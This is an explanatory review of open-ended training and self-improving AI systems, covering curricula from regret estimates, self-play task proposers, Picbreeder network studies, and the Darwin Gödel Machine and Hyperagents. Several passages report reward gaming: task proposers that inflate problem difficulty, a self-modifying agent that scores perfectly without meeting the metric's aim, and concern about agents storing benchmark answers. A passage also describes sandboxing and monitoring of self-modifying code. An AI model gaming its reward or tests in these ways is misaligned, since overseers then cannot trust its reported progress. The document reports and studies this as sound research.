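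The best achievable score is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it by training a second agent on the same levels. Their estimate of regret is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average. The estimate is correctly zero on an impossible level, where both agents fail, but it is also zero on a solvable level that neither agent solves, so the generator gets no reward for making it. In their experiments, agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random levels or on levels designed to make them fail.

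A generator that always picks the level with the highest regret can also get stuck on levels where the agent can't improve. Suppose two levels look identical to the agent, but a prize worth 10 is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. Someone who knew which level it was would always score 10. The agent can't know, so it can do no better than choose a door at random and average 5, which leaves a regret of 5 on each level. If a third level has a regret of 3 that practice could remove, the generator never offers it. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that learning can stall early for this reason, and that an agent trained with a modified method keeps learning.

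The estimates are also often poor. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that this gets worse as environments get larger. This is one reason some researchers choose levels by learnability instead, although that method needs tasks with a clear success or failure.

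### What AdA learned in a month

AdA was the largest test of these ideas before researchers turned to language models to set tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained the agent in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world where each task combines a landscape, a goal and a set of rules about objects (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment.

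XLand can produce more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. For training, the team combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion tasks. Most of these were too easy or too hard for AdA at any given time. The training procedure therefore kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, and a new task could enter only if its estimated regret was higher than the lowest in the archive. Agents trained this way did much better than agents trained on random tasks. The tasks in the archive also became more complex over time, although the selection rule did not include complexity as a criterion.

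AdA learned to work out unfamiliar tasks. It could try each task several times, with the world reset between tries but its memory intact. It first tried different combinations of objects, then repeated what had worked, but more efficiently. Its scores improved with extra tries on over 80% of test tasks, even though its parameters no longer changed. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

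AdA's novelty began to level off after a month, and Hughes and colleagues treat that month as its time horizon for a human observer. The figure is rough because they inferred it from the published results rather than measuring an observer's predictions. They add that AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times as much computing power.

Some experimental evidence supports their explanation that the tasks and the network were too limited. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher than agents trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for a larger network. But the number of tasks is a poor measure of their variety. AdA failed a test that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never occurs in XLand. Training on billions more tasks made from the same parts might not have helped.

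### Language models that set tasks

Choosing tasks by difficulty doesn't guarantee that they are worth learning. An agent could learn to stack three blocks, then four, then five, and each task would be learnable when it came up. *OMNI* (2023) proposed using foundation models to judge which learnable tasks are interesting, since these models were trained on a great deal of human writing about what matters.

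*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) went further and had a language model write new environments as code. The model sees a few related tasks from an archive and suggests another. A separate check then compares the suggestion with the most similar tasks in the archive to determine whether it is interestingly new. This check is useful because the whole archive doesn't fit in the model's input, and because models often judge ideas better than they produce them.

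Designers who use such a judge don't need a formula for what is interesting, but they still choose the model and write its instructions. The model's judgments also reflect human tastes. If Lehman and Stanley are right that stepping stones rarely look promising, it may reject some of the tasks that matter most.

Language models can also set tasks for themselves. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes programming problems and solves them. Every problem is built from a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples. Python runs the code to find the right answer and to check the solver's. If the solver succeeds on a fraction r of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

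1 − r, or 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right twice earns the proposer 0.75, and one that it gets right six times earns 0.25. The reward therefore favours harder problems than p(1 − p) does, but the proposer gets nothing if every attempt fails. If the solver's true chance of success is one in eight, all eight attempts fail 34% of the time. With eight attempts, the average reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about 26% of the time.

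Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 this way. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose by about 10 points to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. The mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although the model had practised only on code. Larger models gained more. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, seemed to level off on the kinds of task it practised, while the larger ones kept improving.

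"Zero data" describes only this stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, which is probably why it could propose sensible problems. Cowsik and Dolev (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, did without this earlier training too. They started with two randomly initialized networks. One proposed programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any computation, and the other learned to predict the programs' output. As they used more computing power, the second network got steadily better at predicting natural data it had never trained on. This is an early proof of concept, but it shows that useful practice material doesn't have to come from people.

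*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model to carry out tasks in video games. The team first trained the agent largely on recordings of people playing, then put it in ASKA, a game it had never trained on. One Gemini model suggested tasks, and another watched video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts.

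The team first tried this with a fixed set of tasks. SIMA 2 initially reached the success threshold of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them, and eventually on all of them. But the team used Gemini's scores both to train the agent and to measure its progress, so these results can't rule out specification gaming. A test in which people gave the instructions provides better evidence. The version that had practised on tasks Gemini suggested got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

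SIMA 2 also practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that produces interactive worlds. It then did better on most test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The tasks were mainly navigation, in a set of worlds that the team had divided up in advance. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn in generated worlds, but not that it would keep learning indefinitely.

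People fix a good deal in all of these systems:

| System | What judges success | What else people fix |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play at Go | The rules of the game | The board and the reward for winning |
| POET | The simulator's score | The walker's body, the physics, how courses are described, and the limits for keeping one |
| AdA | A program that checks the goal | The objects, the kinds of rule, the task pool, and how to estimate regret |
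| Absolute Zero | Python | The three kinds of problem, the base model, and the reward formulas |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini's score for a video | The game or world generator, the scoring guidelines, and what the task-setter should focus on |

### Why these loops stall

A better environment would have helped POET, but self-play with language models still levels off even though they can write an almost unlimited range of problems. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that in long runs, the model that writes the problems learns to game its reward by producing artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver improve. The reward formula in Absolute Zero shows how this could happen, since the solver's success rate can be low either because a problem needs a new idea or because it contains fifty lines of pointless arithmetic.

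Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide. It scores each problem on how clean and natural it is and how relevant it is to a list of target problems that the solver can't yet solve. This may keep the problems useful, but it also directs the process toward those targets.

Problems can also become repetitive in ways that are hard to detect. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of proposed problems stopped growing early in training, around when solvers level off. Standard measures of diversity missed this because they compare wording. A question about a train that covers 120 kilometres in two hours shares few words with one about a tap that fills 120 litres in two hours, but both need the same division. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a diversity illusion. It also describes a second form, where a system checks for variety only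 within the current batch and so returns to the same kinds of question in later rounds.

The problem is worse where no program can check the answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that models then tend to propose tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare, demanding ones, such as tasks with subtle metaphors. Without a reliable success rate, the system also can't measure how hard a task is for the solver, so it may alternate between tasks that are far too easy and far too hard.

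*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by training the judge along with the other roles. The judge learns from pairs of answers, and the researchers assume which answer in each pair is better based on how the model produced it. For instance, they assume that an answer is better if the solver first broke the question into parts. This doesn't have to be true of every pair, but if it were wrong too often, the judge would learn to prefer worse answers. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods the researchers compared it with got worse after two.

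*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research which found that the filter deciding which tasks to train on affected stability more than the design of the proposer's reward did. It also argues that once the tasks contain nothing more for the model to learn, further training mostly teaches the model to imitate itself. A designer could mistake this for progress because the parameters keep changing.

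Sometimes learning stalls because of a problem in the learner. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues trained agents on generated physics puzzles chosen by estimated regret. In the most complex version, the system kept prioritising puzzles that the agents rarely solved. Meanwhile, the agents' parameters grew, their internal representations became less varied, and they got worse at predicting which situations would turn out well.

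Obando-Ceron and colleagues then kept the rule for choosing puzzles and changed only how the agents learned. They limited the size of the parameters and had the agents predict future reward as a spread over a range of values instead of a single number. The agents solved more puzzles without extra practice, and the same changes helped with two other ways of choosing puzzles. The experiment doesn't establish exactly what had gone wrong inside the agents, but it means that when a system stops improving, its designers should check whether the agent can still learn before they conclude that it needs better tasks.

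## Do the two kinds of training build different networks for the same behaviour?

Two models that score equally well on a test can disagree on other inputs, as copies of one image classifier did on pixelated photographs. Even two networks that give the same output for every input can calculate it in different ways. Researchers found an example when they trained new networks to draw pictures from Picbreeder, an open-ended process. The new networks draw the same pictures as the original ones, but the difference in how they calculate them shows up when somebody changes the networks.

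### How visitors bred pictures

Picbreeder ran from 2008 until around 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the site offered mutated offspring to choose from. Visitors could publish pictures to a public gallery, and others could branch from them. Nobody set a shared goal, and visitors could change their minds as they went. If a mutation made an egg look like a teapot, they could start breeding teapots.

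A small neural network generated each picture. The network takes a pixel's position as input (its x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre) and outputs that pixel's colour. Running it on every position produces the whole picture, so the picture shows the network's entire behaviour. Nobody could make such a picture for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

Each neuron inside these networks also produces a number at every position, so researchers can view its activity as an image by colouring the positions according to that number. For example, a neuron that computes a bell curve of x produces a vertical stripe with matching left and right sides. If later neurons get their information about x only from this one, their images must be symmetric too.

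NEAT, the algorithm that mutated the networks, started with very small ones and occasionally added a neuron or a connection, so a network's structure grew as its picture developed.

### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied a Picbreeder network that draws a skull. They rearranged it into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then made a copy with random weights (the parameters on its connections) and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull's colours at all 65,536 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the two skulls looked identical.

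The neurons in the two networks produced very different images. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' images were lopsided and full of fine, irregular detail, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. They found similar differences for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the Picbreeder network for the apple swung the stem around, whereas in the trained network, weights that changed the size of the fruit also changed the stem. Kumar and colleagues chose which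 tests to print, but they tried to show both networks at their best and published the full set.

They call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces do the same job, such as drawing the two sides of a face. It is entangled because things that should vary independently, like the apple and its stem, change together. A unified factored representation has one mechanism for each idea and keeps separate ideas apart. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a single objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, possibly in large models too.

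Two rules for drawing a pair of eyes show how this can happen without affecting the picture. Let g be a function that draws a narrow dark spot where its input is zero:

shared rule: g(|x| − a)

separate rule: g(x + b) + g(x − c)

If a, b and c are all 0.4, both rules draw eyes at −0.4 and 0.4. Raising a to 0.5 moves both eyes outwards, but raising c to 0.5 moves only the right one.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained skull's network was just as well organised as the Picbreeder one, but with each idea spread over a combination of neurons. They redrew each layer using the combinations that varied most, and it looked only slightly more orderly. When they changed weights in random combinations, the trained skull still broke up, while the Picbreeder skull changed in sensible ways.

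### What caused the difference?

Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery mattered. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before they looked like a skull, and later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture and fitted the two sides separately. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison also changed several other things.

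People selected the pictures in Picbreeder, and people tend to like symmetry. The test also used only three pictures, all from Picbreeder, so a small, regular network that could draw each one was sure to exist. Such a network might not exist for an ordinary photograph. Finally, the structure of the Picbreeder networks grew as they evolved, while the trained networks had a fixed structure from the start.

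Kumar and colleagues expect evolution to cause the same problem when it aims at one fixed target, so they don't blame gradient descent itself. They cite an experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley in which NEAT, given Picbreeder pictures as explicit targets, produced networks with more neurons and connections than the original networks. However, extra size is only indirect evidence of fracture.

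In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the role of structure by keeping the wiring pattern of a Picbreeder network, randomising the remaining weights and training the network by gradient descent. Some of the neurons' images became symmetric, but this depended heavily on the training settings.

They also tried removing neurons whose images nearly duplicated others in the same layer, then retraining the network. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its neurons' images clearer and more symmetric. They then changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Some weights passed this test with the new method, but none did in networks cut to the same size by three standard methods. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number varied between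 pictures. The networks' structure therefore seems to explain part of the difference.

Lehman and Stanley have since helped to show that gradient descent can produce more regular networks without an open-ended search. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network to draw the butterfly while a second network tried to compress each neuron's image into two numbers and rebuild it. The first network had to minimise

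error in the picture + λ · error in rebuilding the neurons' images

where λ sets how much the second part counts. Regular images are easier to compress, so this pushes the neurons towards regularity. In successful runs, more of them became symmetric. The method didn't work consistently across random seeds, and it made the butterfly's small body slightly less accurate. Still, designers may be able to get some of Picbreeder's internal order by rewarding it, while still choosing the picture.

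Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether this pressure helps a network learn. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97. Such networks memorise their training problems quickly but may take far longer to solve the rest. With weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero, the median run took 98,000 steps to solve the other half. Adding the best version of the second network cut this to 8,000, though each step required more computation. The experiment shows that rewarding regularity can help a network generalise, but it doesn't compare open-ended and fixed-objective training.

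### Reaching the skull without its stepping stones

Picbreeder is one of Lehman and Stanley's main examples of why a search may need stepping stones that don't resemble its goal. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) note in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that evolution fails when it aims directly at a single Picbreeder picture. It may sometimes succeed, since Kumar and colleagues describe evolved networks that matched their targets. Gradient descent, however, easily reproduced all three of Kumar and colleagues' pictures.

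So an objective that misleads one search method doesn't necessarily mislead another. Evolution finds changes that improve the picture by trial and error, while gradient descent calculates them. The network's structure also matters. When Kumar and colleagues used the skull network's original, irregular structure instead of the layered version, gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts.

This weakens the argument for stepping stones when designers already know exactly what they want. But it doesn't show that they could have discovered the skull by gradient descent, because the training needed a finished skull to copy.

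### Replacing the visitors with models

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and had vision-language models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose the pictures. At the start of a session, a model saw up to 100 pictures from the archive and either branched from one or started from scratch. It then bred pictures for 20 generations and published one. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran each set-up six times. For comparison, they used 9,758 pictures that people had published on the original site.

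The human pictures were more varied and more refined than the models'. People also seemed to take bigger leaps. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a model reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. The models often filled the archive with dozens of small variations on one form.

| Who chose the pictures | Match to everyday objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
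|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Models, basic set-up | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Models, with 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Models, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Models, memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Models, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

The first score measures how well the archive covers 1,824 everyday objects, and the others measure how varied the pictures and their machine-written captions are. In the basic set-up, the models made more recognisable pictures than random choices did, but hardly more varied ones.

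Some randomness in the selections increased variety, but too much made the pictures harder to recognise. Models with no memory of earlier steps kept publishing duplicates. Remembering one step, as in the basic set-up, helped a lot, but models that remembered ten produced many near-identical soda cans. Variety recovered when models remembered the whole session, but this version also told them to publish something new, so memory may not have been the reason.

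The "agents" were all the same model, each with a different personality description added to its instructions. With ten personalities, each agent tended to stick to its own kind of picture. One that was looking for the red of terracotta clay published many almost identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, the captions for the agents' pictures were slightly more varied than those for the human pictures. But 10–20% of the archive was noisy patterns that nobody could interpret, so the variety of the captions probably overstates how many different things the agents had found.

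Earle and colleagues describe the agents as having no explicit objectives, but their instructions were to evolve pictures resembling familiar real-world objects. The agents could choose which objects, so their search was open-ended within a broad goal.

The researchers also changed the weights of one network from these experiments that drew a skull. The picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, so this network was less fractured than the one Kumar and colleagues had trained. But no weight neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye, unlike in the network behind the human-bred skull. This suggests that a network can become partly organised without people choosing each picture. However, this is only one rather crude skull, and NEAT grew this network too, so the growing structure could still explain the result.

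### Do large models have fractured representations?

Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of fracture in language models. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the total wrong every time when the objects were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that it used different methods for the same sum. GPT-4 answered correctly, but the researchers point out that it could still have separate methods that all happen to work, just as the trained skull looked perfect although its network was fractured.

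Correct answers can't rule out fracture, but mistakes count as evidence for it. This makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour, so researchers have to look inside the models.

The findings from language models are more encouraging than the skull. Sheppard and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, Goodfire and others that found orderly internal structures for counting, colours and days of the week. They also cite Nick Cammarata's 2026 article *Neural networks are already clean*, which suggests that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought. But they also cite a test in which GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions after rewording that didn't change the meaning. They suggest that models may represent a topic well only when they have plenty of training data on it. None of these findings compares a language model trained on a fixed objective with one from an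 open-ended process.

### How the networks respond to further training

Designers often retrain a model to fix a fault or add a skill, but they can't predict the effects from its current outputs alone. The two rules for drawing eyes show why. Suppose designers retrain both rules on new examples from the right half of the picture, where the eye is now at 0.5. The shared rule can fit them only by changing a, which also moves the left eye. The separate rule changes c and leaves the left eye where it was. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can be equivalent in everything an observer sees and still respond differently to an intervention.

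Which response is better depends on what the designers want. The network with the shared rule needs fewer examples to learn a wider face, but it can't learn to move one eye alone. A unified representation can therefore spread a change that designers wanted to keep local. Something similar may have happened when training a model on insecure code also made its answers to unrelated questions hostile.

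Changing weights by hand gives only indirect evidence about the effects of further training, because gradient descent changes weights specifically to reduce a loss. A more direct test would be to train copies of both networks on the same new task and measure what else changes. Sheppard and colleagues cite a forthcoming report by Lehman and Stanley on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. According to the report's title, unified factored representations resist this.

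## Are today's self-improving AI systems open-ended?

Besides generating new tasks, another way to keep an AI system improving is to let it change itself, including the part that makes the changes. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement because each improvement may help the system find the next one. The best-known recent systems use open-ended search to find such changes, but people still choose the score used to judge which changes are improvements.

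In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules without such proofs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who had to interpret its results and remove unproductive rules by hand. Modern systems instead use automatic tests, which somebody has to choose.

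### How the Darwin Gödel Machine changes itself

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proofs with coding benchmarks. Their system improves a coding agent made up of a language model and a scaffold. The scaffold is the code that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls how it works. The agent can rewrite the scaffold but not the model. Because rewriting a scaffold is itself a coding task, they expect an agent that gets better at coding to also get better at improving itself.

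A run starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. Each new agent then takes four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Have a language model read the record of a task the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent write this improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on coding tasks. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

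The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is how many of its children can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine such children has a weight of 0.050. One that solves only 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be chosen. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it only counts children and doesn't measure how differently the agents behave.

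After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. A separate run used Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, and raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the kind a human engineer might make, such as letting agents replace specific passages of text when the first agent could only replace whole files. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

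OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of SWE-bench Verified's problems in training, and that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws make the 50.0% score hard to interpret, but they matter less for the improvement from the first agent to the last, since both used the same model and faced the same tests.

The changes also helped on other tasks and with other language models, but by varying amounts. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the first agent's 20.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the original scaffold. But the scaffold from the Polyglot run, which had used OpenAI's o3-mini, improved the Polyglot scores of two Claude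 models by only about one point each. Some of the changes probably made up for weaknesses of a particular model.

### The archive mattered more than the recursion

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The scores below are for the subsets of tasks that guided the search, on which the first agent scored 20.0% and 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
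|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system raised its SWE-bench score by 30 points. When the first agent made all the changes, so that the process was not recursive, the score still rose by 19 points. Without the archive of old agents to branch from, it rose by only 3. Keeping the archive therefore accounted for more of the gain than letting improved agents make the changes.

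The family line of the best SWE-bench agent shows why old agents were useful. The children created at iterations 4 and 56 each scored worse than their parents, but their descendants later beat every earlier agent. A search that always branched from the best agent would have missed these stepping stones.

The exact gaps are uncertain. The Polyglot subset has 50 tasks, so the 8-point gap between the first two rows is only four tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is a less likely explanation. However, the full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each. Some of the full system's lead may come from the extra computation, although better agents also cost more to run.

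### What the system could not change

Zhang and colleagues kept several parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine out of its own reach:

- the parameters of the language model
- the benchmarks and how they score an agent
- the rules for choosing parents and admitting agents to the archive
- the step that turns a failed task into a proposed improvement

Some of these limits also served as safeguards. The system could edit only the agent's own Python code. It ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to the rest of the computer, and each run had a strict time limit. The researchers monitored scores and code changes, and could use the archive to trace any agent's ancestry. They found no harmful behaviour, although the system tested changes without a person approving each one first. They also read the changes to check that agents weren't storing answers to particular tasks, because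 the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests. An appendix on hallucination shows that a self-modifying agent can earn a perfect score on a metric without achieving what the metric was meant to measure.

People chose how to score the Darwin Gödel Machine, as they did for AlphaGo. But AlphaGo's opponent improved along with it, whereas a benchmark runs out of unsolved tasks. Agents with a perfect score can't become parents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, since their results give no indication of how to improve them. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks change too, which they say would free the system from a single objective, "as in true open-ended processes". Their current system is better described as an open-ended search method applied to a bounded problem.

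### What Hyperagents made editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on coding skill being useful for both its tasks and self-modification. This fails in other domains, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group of researchers, addresses this by giving each agent two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that changes the code. Both belong to one program, and the meta agent can edit all of it, including itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that analysed failures and proposed improvements. The meta agent in *Hyperagents* starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code, and it can develop its own procedure.

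On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the old one. Zhang and colleagues then tried two tasks other than editing code repositories. In one, agents predicted whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. In the other, they wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write a reward for getting the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives the median test score over five runs.

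| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by people for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent makes all the changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The paper review score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but the meaningful improvement was mostly from about 0.5 to 0.710. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and one later version scored 0.49 while accepting 99% of papers. Hyperagents' advantage over the customised Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant in either task, but Hyperagents clearly made the customisation unnecessary.

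The meta agents also built tools for their own work, such as a record of scores and a memory for lessons from earlier versions. According to one note in this memory, one version of the paper reviewer had been too harsh, and a later correction had made it far too lenient. The next change was meant to strike a balance.

### Did the system get better at improving itself?

A better final agent doesn't show that the process of improvement got better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compare the results. Of the 114 studies of self-improvement in the review, 26 claimed a better improver, but only 4 of those made this comparison. Among the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, only 22% evaluated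 two or more reruns of the whole process.

*Hyperagents* includes an experiment close to this test. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from the runs on papers and robots and had them improve the initial task agent at an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent was kept fixed and given 50 iterations. The original meta agent produced a median improvement of 0.0, while those from the earlier runs produced 0.620.

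This is good evidence that the meta agents had learned something general about improving agents. The size of the effect is less certain. The first task agent again scored zero because it used the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. Iterations also don't all use the same amount of resources, so the budgets matched only roughly.

A longer experiment suggests the advantage is mainly a head start. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, runs that began with experienced agents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and scoring stay the same.

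In a further experiment, the system could also edit the rule for choosing parents. It started with random choices, and in every run it soon arrived at variants of a well-known method that gives a bonus to options with few tries. The average score across both tasks was 0.428 with random choices, 0.491 with the system's own rules and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. The experiment shows that a system can take over this part of the search, but none of these differences was significant, so it doesn't show that the system does it better.

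Hyperagents can change how it searches for improvements much more freely than the Darwin Gödel Machine can. But it has no more control over what counts as an improvement, because people still choose the tasks and the evaluator that scores the results.

### AlphaEvolve, Recursive and automated research

AlphaEvolve also uses language models and an archive, but it usually improves a program that its users supply, not its own code. It contributes to self-improvement when its results help people build better AI, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists it among systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development. Its users choose the problem and write the evaluator that scores the programs.

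The company Recursive wants to automate AI research as a whole. Its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. According to Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), the system draws on "principles of open-ended algorithms". The same page describes it as automating research for a target objective, and reports results on three:

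- Train a small language model as well as possible in five minutes on one GPU, the kind of chip that trains most AI models. The system lowered the model's error from the previous best of 0.9372 bits per byte to 0.9109.
- Train a small language model to a set level as fast as possible. It cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
- Speed up 235 small programs that run on GPUs. It raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is an estimate of the best possible performance.

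On the first task, the system also started from a much simpler model and reduced the model's error from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the best result from a community of people and their agents. Recursive acknowledges that the underlying language models may already have contained knowledge of some of the community's techniques.

Recursive chose these benchmarks partly because they have clear metrics and evaluators that it could protect against reward hacking. Those are sensible reasons if the aim is to measure progress, but they also mean that people had already decided what was worth improving, so the results don't show whether the system would choose good research problems. In a talk, Recursive's Richard Socher (2026) distinguishes self-improving research systems from short optimisation runs on the five-minute training task. By that standard, the first result is closer to an optimisation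 run.

Independent tests of research agents also tend to set the target in advance. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect tested 18 language models on a single challenge, finding a better optimiser for training a small model quickly. It did 153 runs in total, some lasting eight days. The company was not confident that methods from this kind of challenge would work at larger scale or be useful in real training.

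In practice, people also remain most involved in choosing the target. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an Anthropic essay reporting that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, but that deciding which problems matter was still a bottleneck. They divide this bottleneck into two problems: checking whether a line of research has worked, and deciding what deserves evaluation. Better evaluators can help with the first, but an evaluator can't do the second because it takes the goal as given.

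### Why gains depend on the verifier

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, distinguishes two things that researchers often call by the same name. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria for improvement or the process that produces it, without a fixed external evaluator. Nearly all the papers are in the first group, as are the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve and Recursive's system. Hyperagents goes part of the way towards the second, because it changes the improvement process but keeps the external evaluator.

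The survey ranks evaluators by how trustworthy they are, from formal verifiers, such as programs that check every step of a proof, down to a model's unaided assessment of its own work. It finds that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with stronger evaluators. Models that train themselves do well at code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and get worse where answers are hard to check.

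A self-improving system keeps whatever its evaluator approves, including mistakes. Suppose half of all proposed changes are good, and the evaluator accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the changes the system keeps are good. If the evaluator instead accepts 60% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones, only about 55% of the changes it keeps are good, and the system builds its next version on many mistakes. Consistent with this, research on self-correction finds that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and can make their answers worse. Most new systems in the survey therefore rely on some external signal.

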